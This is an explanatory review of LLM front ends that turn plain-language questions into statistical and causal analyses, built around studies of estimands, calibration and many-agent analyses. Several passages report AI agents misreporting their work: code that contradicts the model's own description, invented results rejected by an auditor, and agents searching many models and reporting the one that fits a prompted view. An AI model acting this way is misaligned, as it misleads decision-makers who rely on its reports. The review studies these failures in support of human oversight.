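# Plain-language interfaces to statistical and causal models, and what they hide from the people who oversee decisions

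## What a plain-language front end does, and what a decision-maker needs to know

A plain-language front end is software, usually a large language model, that takes a question in ordinary words and returns a statistical result in ordinary words. The person asking writes no code and doesn't need to know the name of any method. The front end gets its numbers from an underlying model, which is a statistical, predictive or causal procedure. The decision-maker acts on the answer, and the organisation also expects them to catch any errors in it.

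Such systems are already in daily use. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude models handle 95% of the company's internal business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy overall. These are questions such as how many users were active last week; the company's data scientists still do the causal modelling. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed forty-five systems of this general kind and found that most concentrate on exploring data and fitting models, most neglect the earlier step of working out what the business needs to know, and over 90% have no explicit mechanism for trust and safety.

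A plain-language front end is appealing because few managers have the training to do a causal analysis. But someone who gets the answer this way may not notice what a statistician would have raised: how uncertain the number is, whether it applies to the case at hand, and whether something else explains it.

### From a typed question to a written answer

Causal-Copilot, a research system from the University of California San Diego, automates the whole sequence (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The user uploads a table of data and types a request, for instance to find the causal links between smoking and cancer while controlling for socioeconomic factors. The language model turns the request into structured instructions. Software then fills in missing values, rescales variables and tests the data for properties that affect the choice of method, such as whether relationships look linear. The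 language model picks one of more than twenty methods, sets its parameters and runs it. If the run crashes, the model uses the error message to revise the settings and tries again. Finally, it fills in a report template and gives the user a PDF with graphs and a written interpretation. Users can step in at set checkpoints, but they don't have to.

*Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates causal discovery from effect estimation. Causal discovery looks for which variables influence which, and draws the result as a graph of arrows. Effect estimation puts a size on one of those arrows. Causal-Copilot does both, but its main experiments test discovery. On simulated clinical data, where the true graph was known, it scored 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that chose from the same menu of methods without the diagnostic tests, scored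 0.04. This large gain is evidence that automated method choice can be done well, but it is little evidence about whether a stated effect size is right, which is what a manager usually wants to know.

Wang and colleagues print a sample report on earthquakes that is meant to estimate the effect of a variable named "area" on deaths. The printed text never defines "area", and refers to variations in it "whether measured by size, population density, or geographical features". The report mostly reads smoothly, but in place of an explanation of the variables it has a leftover chatbot line asking the user to supply the text.

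CausalAgent, from Guangdong University of Technology, uses three language-model agents: one cleans and summarises the data, one picks and runs a causal discovery method, and one writes the report. Zhu, Chen and Cai (2026), in *CausalAgent*, demonstrate it on measurements of eleven signalling molecules in human immune cells. After the user types a single instruction to conduct a causal analysis, the system selects a method and produces a report that names two of the molecules as master regulators and recommends them as priority targets for drug research. The user then asks how intervening on a protein called Mek would affect another called Erk. The system replies by combining its causal graph with "domain priors", or background knowledge about the subject. Zhu and colleagues list quantitative effect estimation as future work, so this reply was not based on a calculated effect.

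### Three jobs for one language model

A language model can do three quite different jobs in these systems, and most confusion in the subject comes from mixing them.

A plain-language front end can narrate, which means that a language model puts into words a result an underlying model has already produced. For example, a hospital that has used the same risk score for years might now add a paragraph of explanation to each score. The paragraph doesn't change the score, so the wording needs checking.

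The front end can choose the analysis: which rows of data to include, what to adjust for, and which method to run. The result then depends on the language model, even though ordinary statistical code computes it. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) studied whether a new type of entertainment kept Netflix subscribers from leaving. They gave a written analysis plan to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran a defensible regression and returned a polished report. They then gave the same plan to the same model through the company's own tool, which imposes fixed statistical routines and checks. The new estimate was a quarter of the old one. Part of that drop may reflect a change of question, because the tool also discarded members who were almost certain to try, or not to try, the new offering, and the smaller estimate applies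 only to those who remained. Even so, a reader could not have told from the first report's polish that another analysis would produce such a different estimate.

The language model can also answer from its own knowledge, with no underlying statistical or causal model, and the text may look exactly like the other two kinds. Chou and colleagues tested something close to this on ten simulated datasets with known true effects. Given only the plan, a few rows of data and the location of the full file, Sonnet 4.6 produced estimates that bore no relation to the true effects. Inside the Netflix tool, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten datasets. When it wrote and ran its own code, it was less accurate than inside the tool and less well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence was a poorer match for how often it was right. Netflix built the tool it was testing. Chou and colleagues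 expect newer models to do better, so the size of the gap will change, but recalling an answer will still be different in kind from computing one.

It can take effort to tell from the outside whether a model estimated an answer from the data or recited it. One of the Netflix tests used a famous study of job training, which found a gain of $1,794 in yearly earnings. That figure appears throughout the economics literature, so a model could recite it. The team renamed the columns, resampled the data and shifted the true effect by known amounts to see whether the model's estimates would move too. They did when the data was in the prompt. A manager reading a single answer can't make this comparison.

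Both research systems described above mix the jobs. Causal-Copilot runs its discovery method, checks each arrow by repeating the analysis on resampled data, and passes arrows of middling confidence to the language model. The language model may then restore an arrow with weak statistical support, or remove or reverse one that looks implausible. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, object to this kind of arrangement. They argue that once the language model has influenced the graph, an arrow may reflect the data, common belief in the training text, the wording of the prompt or plain invention, and nobody can separate these afterwards. They would let language models inspect data, explain methods and draft reports, but not supply arrows.

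Human analysts use background knowledge too, though, and they should delete an arrow running from deaths to the calendar year. Wang and colleagues also bar the language model from overriding arrows that the resampling strongly supports. Zheng and colleagues would allow background knowledge, but they want a person to approve it openly before it enters the analysis. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the decision-maker can see where each part of an answer came from, and on that point Zheng and colleagues seem right.

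### A hospital manager asks about phone calls

Take an invented case. A hospital manager wants to know whether phoning patients after discharge reduces readmissions, and types that question into a front end connected to the hospital's records. The records hold these figures:

| | Phoned after discharge | Not phoned |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readmissions | 112 | 176 |
| Readmission rate | 11.2% | 17.6% |

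The front end reports that calls cut readmissions by 6.4 percentage points. The subtraction is correct, but the reply leaves out the margin of error, which patients the figure applies to, and whether the patients who got calls were similar to those who didn't to begin with.

The margin of error is one way to express uncertainty, the range of true values consistent with the data. With a thousand patients in each group, chance alone could shift the difference by a few points either way. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.3 to 9.5 points. A programme that barely pays for itself at 3.3 points might be well worth its cost at 9.5. The interval accounts only for chance, so it would look the same if the comparison were unfair.

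The figure may not hold for patients unlike those it was estimated from. Using it for them is extrapolation, and machine-learning researchers call such cases out-of-distribution. If the 2,000 patients were mostly elderly people with heart failure and the manager plans to phone new mothers, the 6.4 points may be irrelevant to the plan. The manager would not see this from the calculation, because the software can apply the same number to anybody.

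If the groups were not alike, an association between them may be misleading because of confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, the nurses may have mostly reached patients who were well enough to pick up the phone and would have stayed out of hospital anyway. Confounding can be large enough to reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In the job-training study, training raised earnings by $1,794 in the experiment. Chou and colleagues report that comparing the same trainees with people from a general household survey makes training appear to lower earnings by $15,205.

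Beneath all this lies a plainer problem, which is that the manager's question has not yet fixed a quantity to estimate. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, want researchers to state it in terms that exist outside any statistical model, before anyone argues about methods. International guidance on clinical trials breaks it into five parts, which Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues (2025), in *Are estimands being correctly used?*, set out. For the phone calls they would be:

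- The treatment. Is it one attempted call, or a completed conversation with a nurse?
- The population. Everyone discharged, or only those with a working number?
- The outcome. Readmission within a week or within three months, and to this hospital or to any?
- The summary measure. The same data give a drop of 6.4 percentage points or a drop of 36% in relative terms, and the second sounds a good deal more impressive.
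- Events that interrupt the plan. Some patients never answer, and some die at home, which keeps them out of the readmission count.

An assumption is a condition the result depends on. Concluding from "phoned patients had fewer readmissions" that "calls cut readmissions" assumes that the two groups did not differ in any other relevant way. The assumption is hidden if the answer on the screen does not state it. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, writes that an estimate means something only relative to a target and to a defensible account of how the data and the treatment came about. In the hospital, that account would begin with how the nurses decided whom to phone.

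### What oversight asks of the manager

Oversight here means that someone can notice when an answer should not be acted on and is free to act on what they notice. The manager can do this without being able to run the analysis. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes an effective overseer as having the power to change what happens, control over their own actions and attention, the right intentions, and enough knowledge of the situation to head off the risk, even if that knowledge is imperfect.

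A front end most directly affects what a decision-maker knows. A manager who has full authority to reject the answer and wants to get it right may still approve a useless programme because the sentence on the screen gave no reason for doubt. Yet *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to interpret output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence) and be able to disregard or reverse the output.

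Front ends should be compared with what a manager would have had before them, not with a manager who understands everything. That would have been something like the table above, or a bar chart of its last row. The table gives the group sizes, so a trained reader can work out the margin of error. It also contains no causal claim, which the prose added with the verb "cut". But the table doesn't show how the nurses chose whom to phone either, and many managers would have looked at 11.2 and 17.6 and concluded for themselves that the calls caused the difference.

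Experts often failed to define their estimands clearly too. Clark and colleagues cite a review of 255 randomised trials in six leading medical journals, in which no trial clearly stated every part of its estimand. They also searched UK research applications from 2011 to 2020 and found 81 trial protocols that tried to define one, but only 36% of these defined the population correctly. The protocols were mostly for large, industry-funded drug trials, so the people preparing a hospital's monthly dashboard are unlikely to have been more careful.

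The older arrangement included an analyst, whose role is easy to overlook. Anthropic observes that pointing a language model at a data warehouse can create "a false sense of precision", because it cuts people off from the colleagues and documentation that used to steer them to the right data. Its own figures suggest how much that steering mattered. Claude answered no more than 21% of test questions correctly without written guidance on which data to use and how, and more than 95% with it. When the guidance went unmaintained, accuracy fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month.

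However, a front end can also show information that a chart never did, such as the assumptions behind an answer. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that assumes the last seven or thirty days if a user asks about growth without giving dates and ignores its request to clarify. The agent then lists its assumptions and steps beside the answer, with links to the underlying results. People seem to want this. In the user research behind *Lexara* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models that answer questions about data with charts, participants valued replies that stated their filters and time frames. One said, "If you assume individual profit values, say so." Anthropic adds a footer to every response showing where the data came from, how fresh they are and who owns them. It counts the footer among its few defences against plausible but wrong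 answers that people use without objection, and says it has no robust solution yet.

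## From a question to an analysis: the choices made on the user's behalf

Someone has to settle at least six things before the hospital manager's question about phone calls can produce a number, and the front end will fill in whatever the manager leaves open. Besides the outcome and the population, which are parts of the estimand, these are:

- The comparison. An analyst could compare phoned patients with unphoned patients from the same month, or with everyone discharged in the year before the calls began.
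- The adjustment. Age and diagnosis are obvious things to adjust for. Attendance at a follow-up appointment is a trap, because the call may have prompted the visit, and adjusting for it would then remove part of the effect.
- Missing data. Some records don't show whether a nurse phoned. An analyst can drop those patients, count them as not phoned, or fill in a likely value.
- The test. The simplest tests treat patients as independent of one another. Patients on the same ward share nurses, and a test that allows for this will usually give a wider margin of error.

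The manager asked only about a kind of treatment and a kind of outcome, which settles almost none of this. Each of the six is an analytic choice, meaning a decision that could defensibly have been made differently. Three options for each would give 729 different analyses.

Published studies can involve even more choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had an AI agent list the decisions open to an analyst in ten studies from a management journal. It found 10 to 28 per study. A separate agent rated the 1,857 options for these decisions and judged about half valid, a third arguable and the rest invalid.

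### When past decisions shaped the records

Some analytic choices are matters of taste, but others have a right answer once it is clear what the decision-maker wants the number for. Researchers can check whether a language model finds that answer. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) did this for decision dependency, which arises when past decisions affected the outcomes in the data.

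One of their settings is a child-welfare hotline, where a worker takes a call about a child and decides whether the agency should investigate. Families it investigates also get counselling and home visits. The records show whether anyone called again about the same child within six months. A worker handling a new call needs to know how likely another call is if the agency does nothing, but many of the recorded outcomes come from families the agency helped.

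Write X for what the worker knows about a family, and Y for whether another call came. Y(0) is whether another call would have come without an investigation. Then E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome for families of a given kind, and E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome for the same families if the agency had left them all alone. An invented case shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Families with several earlier calls | Families with none |
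|---|---|---|
| Share investigated in the past | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of another call if investigated | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of another call if not investigated, E[Y(0) \| X] | 40% | 20% |
| Rate in the records, E[Y \| X] | 13% | 19.5% |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the two rows above it. For the first group it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. A model fitted to all the records would therefore rate the first group as safer, even though these families are twice as likely to come back without help. An agency that followed the model would stop investigating the families who gain most from it. The model would still look accurate because it would predict the records well.

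The usual fix is to fit the model only to families the agency did not investigate (T = 0). This assumes that E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0], which holds if investigated and uninvestigated families with the same X would have fared alike without an investigation. This condition is called conditional ignorability. The fix also requires that some families at every value of X went uninvestigated. If workers investigated some families because of something alarming they heard on the phone but did not record, the refitted model would understate the risk.

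Zhang and Coston gave eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, a list of variables and ten rows of data, and asked for code. Besides the hotline, they used a healthcare setting (which patients to enrol in a care-management programme) and an employment setting (whom to offer job training). In each, the decision-maker needs the expected outcome without the intervention. They sent every request thirty times under each of seven prompts, for 9,240 responses. They did not run the code but had a language model judge whether it would estimate the right quantity. Its judgments matched those of one of the researchers on 104 of 105 responses in the main check on newer models.

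The barest prompt gave no guidance. Three prompts added a plain-language account of the setting, with the target left implicit, stated briefly or spelled out. Another gave the target in mathematical notation along with the ignorability assumption, and another just told the model to train on people who had not received the intervention. The fullest prompt combined the notation, the assumption and the procedure. These are the shares of responses whose code estimated the right quantity under three of the seven:

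| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Six older models, plain description, target implicit | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Six older models, full specification | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer models, plain description, target implicit | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Five newer models, full specification | 100% | 100% | 100% |

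The bare prompt gave the models enough information to identify the problem, although a model fitted to all the records could be defended as a literal answer to the request for a model of repeat calls. The prompt included the purpose, to "inform future screening decisions", and its list of variables explained that investigated families received services.

The differences between settings probably have mundane causes. The employment data come from the famous job-training study, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included the literature on it. In healthcare, only about 0.9% of the patients were in the programme, so ignoring enrolment would barely change the average prediction. The child-welfare figure is more worrying because the agency had investigated about half the cases.

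The near-perfect scores came from full specifications, which included conditional expectations, and a user who can write those hardly needs a plain-language interface. The plain description is closer to what a manager might type, and it was enough for the newer models, but it included a warning that outcomes might differ depending on whether the agency investigated. A manager who doesn't know that this matters is unlikely to mention it. Experts may not correct the agent's choices either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic trial in which expert analysts followed their agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about matters such as outcomes and populations.

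A model can also predict the wrong thing for reasons other than decision dependency. The healthcare setting uses cost as a stand-in for need. The same substitution led a widely used algorithm to understate how sick Black patients were, and choosing different training records would not fix it.

### Problems that appear in the prose and stay in the code

A language model can describe decision dependency correctly and then write code that ignores it. Without guidance, the newer models did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, mentioned the problem in 28 of its 30 child-welfare responses and fixed it in none.

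Many of these responses did warn the user. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the text explicitly stated that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. One employment response included the sentence "This model predicts outcomes under the historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment." A statistician would understand from this that the model is unfit for deciding whom to train, but a manager could easily take it for a routine caveat. Zhang and Coston did not test how readers interpreted it.

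Sometimes the text was wrong about the code. Zhang and Coston counted a claim as misleading if it wrongly stated that the code estimated the right quantity, or if it misdescribed the code. Among the older models, such claims were more common with a plain description of the setting (8.1% of responses) than with no guidance (3.8%), probably because the description contained the terms used in the right answer and weaker models repeated them without changing the code. Among the newer models, the rates were 0.15% with the description and 1.1% with no guidance.

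A user could ask the model whether it had dealt with the problem. Zhang and Coston tried this with the six older models on the hotline task, and the replies were informative but unstable. When the models could answer with a percentage or "not applicable", they chose "not applicable" for 306 of 410 responses with the wrong code and for only 104 of 830 with the right code. But in 331 of 1,260 cases, a model chose "not applicable" on the percentage scale and gave a confidence level for the same code when the options were in words.

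### Many agents on one dataset

Decision dependency has a known fix, but many other choices have no single right option, and human experts choose differently. In a well-known 2018 experiment, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Such experiments are slow and expensive to organise with people, but researchers can now run hundreds of AI agents on one dataset and log every step.

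In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 complete analyses from agents built on four language models. The agents analyzed the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and an American election survey. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance, so agents could differ only in how they estimated it. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. Among the remaining runs, estimates from the election survey still ranged from negative to positive.

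They also varied the instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible, told others that it was implausible, and encouraged others to look for supporting results. The share of agents declaring the hypothesis supported was higher under the most encouraging instruction than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and by 66 on the programming trial. The auditor caught many, but not all, of the agents that had been encouraged to find support. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

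*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that beliefs alone had a large effect on agents' estimates. The agents studied whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, using the same survey data that 42 human teams with a stated view had already analysed. Each agent read a short paragraph stating a view, for instance for or against immigration, and was then told to analyse the data rigorously, without being asked for a particular result. Human teams on opposite sides differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the change in support they estimated for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection with attitudes to welfare.

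The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, each agent fitted a hundred models over ten rounds and then picked one to report. Agents with opposing views got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap grew as they searched. The logs show how two agents diverged after getting essentially the same negative estimate. The one with anti-immigration views took it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and went on to adjust for them. Each step is reasonable. A user's opinions may therefore have little influence on the result when a front end runs one quick analysis, but more when it keeps refining the analysis until the user is satisfied.

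Agents also disagree when nobody gives them a view. In a pilot for their work on published papers, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents running on Claude models test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. When testing whether trading volume had changed, agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both results are correct, because the fund's price rose. This choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between agents.

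The answer a user gets can depend on the product. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one statistic, and every agent running on the larger Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. To measure trading volume, 34 of 35 agents from OpenAI counted shares rather than dollars. After reading an AI peer review, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Showing agents the five top-rated reports sharply narrowed the spread among those using the same kind of measure, but much of this looked like imitation. In the volume test, most agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and most that had counted shares switched to dollars.

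Agreement among AI analyses is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a habit. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave GPT-5.2 the task that 164 human finance teams had completed on European futures data. The model's estimates varied less than the teams' estimates and, on the more complex hypotheses, were systematically shifted away from them. The model mostly fitted a straight-line trend, while the human teams used several methods. It also rarely removed outliers or unusual trading periods, though a fair number of the human teams did. Huang and colleagues add that some human habits are debatable too, so departing from them can be an improvement.

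### Why one answer cannot show the spread

A manager who asks once receives one analysis, and its margin of error covers only chance, not the choice of method. On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that had passed an AI review. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so even a careful reader who took one interval at face value would have been far too confident.

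Checking the report more closely doesn't solve this, because usually nothing in it is wrong. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports from the opposing camps, with similar rates for both. In a sample of the reports, 78% were passed by a majority of human reviewers with doctoral-level training. The reviewers read summaries about as detailed as a published paper, so they couldn't tell whether an agent had tried a hundred models and reported the one it preferred.

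The write-up also omits some of what the code did. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) compared the code with the write-up for 204 of the AI analyses of the football data and 19 analyses by human teams. From the text alone, they could recover about 64% of the coded decisions in the AI reports and 53% in the human ones, so the AI reports were more open on this dataset. Published papers have the same weakness. In five of the ten studies that Gao and Xiao examined, the study's own data did not support its claim that the result was robust.

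Readers can see the spread only if someone runs the other analyses. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value. To calculate it, they find the share of acceptable analyses with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low, then double the smaller share. A value of 0.03 means the result is in the outer 3% of results from acceptable analyses. Of the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% fell in the outer 5%. The full set of comparison analyses cost about $100, so expense is no longer much of an obstacle. But the m-value depends on which analyses the agents produce, and Huang and colleagues found that those can be a narrow selection.

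### Mistakes that an expert would catch

Some choices are errors rather than defensible differences in judgement. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, tested Claude on past work by its own analysts and describes the results in *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst*. One test was a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change over time in a group that got a programme with the change in a group that did not. The method assumes that without the programme both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data violated the model's core assumptions. Claude did not reach that conclusion in any run, even when its model and estimates were nearly identical to theirs. It raised concerns in some runs, but in most it presented the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive.

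In another test, agents had to merge a set of administrative spreadsheets whose definitions changed partway through the series. When the prompt told them to deal with any changes as appropriate, every run produced a clean dataset that was wrong. About 20% of runs succeeded when the prompt gave the year of the change, and all succeeded when it gave the new definition. Like the experiments by Zhang and Coston, this suggests that agents can carry out the right procedure but often fail to see that they need it. Every run succeeded when the spreadsheets had no such change, and on a prediction task with a clear score the agents beat the human benchmark every time. Nesta doesn't say how many runs it made, and its standard for the difference-in-differences test is its own team's judgement.

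Repeating a request does not guard against errors of this kind. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The model named the right statistical framework in all nine analysis plans it drafted, and its basic survival estimates were nearly identical across 17 completed runs. But a good plan did not predict correct code, and the same coding errors recurred in independent runs within each version of the product, so getting the same figure three times would not have been a good reason to trust it. Wu and colleagues rated eight of the 17 narrative summaries fully satisfactory, and two runs produced errors that mattered clinically.

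*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks that measures how often agents go wrong in choosing and running a statistical test. An agent gets a hypothesis and a dataset and must decide, yes or no, whether the data show a significant effect. GPT-5.4 decided correctly on 92.9% of the easier tasks, but on only 58.3% of the harder ones, which require careful modelling or contain flawed data. It both decided correctly and gave a p-value close to the reference figure 30.5% of the time. That stricter score is somewhat harsh, because two defensible tests can give different p-values, but the wrong decisions are harder to excuse. In one cancer task, the model identified a few extreme data points, fitted a straight line anyway, and reported a highly significant association that those points had created.

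OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and has since replaced it several times, so the score is out of date. Newer models are clearly better at noticing problems when the request contains a clue, as the hotline experiment shows. It is less clear whether they have improved at noticing problems without one. Nesta first ran its tests on Claude Opus 4.6, repeated them on the later Claude Fable 5, and saw no change.

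Newer models also differ widely in what they disclose. Zhang and Coston told models to train only on families the agency had not investigated, so the result depended on the assumption that those families were comparable to the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 named at least one such assumption in 29 of 30 responses, while GPT-6 Sol, released in the same period, named none in 30.

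## Uncertainty: how margins of error are put into words and how readers take them

The hospital's records show a drop in readmissions of 6.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 9.5. If the front end reports this as "calls substantially cut readmissions", the manager can't tell whether the calls might fail to cover their cost, because the same sentence could also describe an interval from 6.3 to 6.5 or from 0.1 to 12.7.

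Asking the front end how sure it is may not help, because "confidence" can mean several things here:

- The underlying model's statistical uncertainty, which the interval from 3.3 to 9.5 expresses.
- The language model's confidence in its own answer. It could be 99% sure that it did the subtraction correctly, and the interval would be just as wide. Equally, a huge dataset could give a very narrow interval while the language model is unsure whether a column headed "contact" records phone calls at all.
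- The reader's confidence, which is how sure the manager feels about the answer after reading it.

In a front end's output, "95% confident that calls reduce readmissions" could describe either the statistical result or the front end's own reliability. A manager reading it may come away with a level of confidence that matches neither.

### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Researchers can measure calibration for language models and for readers, usually with the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares confidence with accuracy. They collect many answers with a confidence level for each, and sort them into bins by confidence. Within each bin they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

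ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, conf_b is their average confidence and acc_b is the share that were right. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average confidence | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Right answers | 9 (45%) | 18 (60%) | 40 (80%) |
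| Gap | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115, so confidence differed from accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average. A perfect score is zero. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so the score doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

A low ECE is not enough for oversight. In the example, 67 of the 100 answers are right, so a system that gave its confidence as 67% every time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence figures wouldn't show which 33 answers to distrust. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Discrimination probably matters more than ECE to a manager who has to catch the wrong answers.

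### How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. One human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and a minute per question. These are some of the results:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 |
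| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The best models were off by about 7 points on average, which is accurate enough to be useful. But on a measure that penalises confident errors heavily, five of the fifteen models did worse than random guessing with a constant confidence of 25%. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst, even though it is a new model. A company that picks a small model to save money could get much less reliable confidence statements.

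All of these models now have successors, and the questions were very unlike data analysis. One asked where a marble would be after someone put it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turned the mug over. Some asked for facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The Netflix tests showed that one model's calibration can depend on its set-up, so a good score on a quiz may not carry over to a front end.

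Some researchers doubt that stated confidence can be trusted at all. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a different kind of model, holds that a stated confidence is just more generated text, and that a language model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". This view fits the small models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which gave near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. It fits the best models in ConfidenceBench less well.

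There is also evidence that language models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models, almost unrelated to the internal signal behind their stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This steering requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack.

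### What readers believe after reading an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how confident models were in their answers with how confident readers were in them. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The team measured each model's confidence from its internal probabilities. They then showed 301 people forty questions each, with the model's answer and explanation but not its probability, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

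With the models' default explanations, readers were much less well calibrated than the models. This difference is the calibration gap. On the exam questions, most of the readers' error was overconfidence. Readers were also barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, as these AUC figures show:

| | Model's own probability | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
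| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this second difference the discrimination gap. Their choice of questions may have exaggerated readers' overconfidence. They picked roughly equal numbers of questions from each level of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. The selection doesn't so easily explain why readers were poor at spotting wrong answers.

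In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised it, without making readers better at spotting errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to matter. The models are old, but this finding is about readers, and it suggests that a manager may trust a three-page report on phone calls more than a one-line answer because it is longer.

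Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, but this match was simulated. Participants saw sure and unsure wording regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers later selected the responses where the two happened to match. Nobody used a system whose hedges were consistently reliable, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on them. The matched wording also didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers, and across the multiple-choice experiments they went along with the model 82% of the time. A manager who learns that an answer is shaky, though, can at least ask an analyst.

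In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied what people do with an AI's answers when they can check them. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For some participants, half of its answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems"; for others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

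| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. The impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. The team placed the hedges at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably made people more careful, which helped because the AI was wrong so often. The same hedges on a system that is right 95% of the time might do more harm than good.

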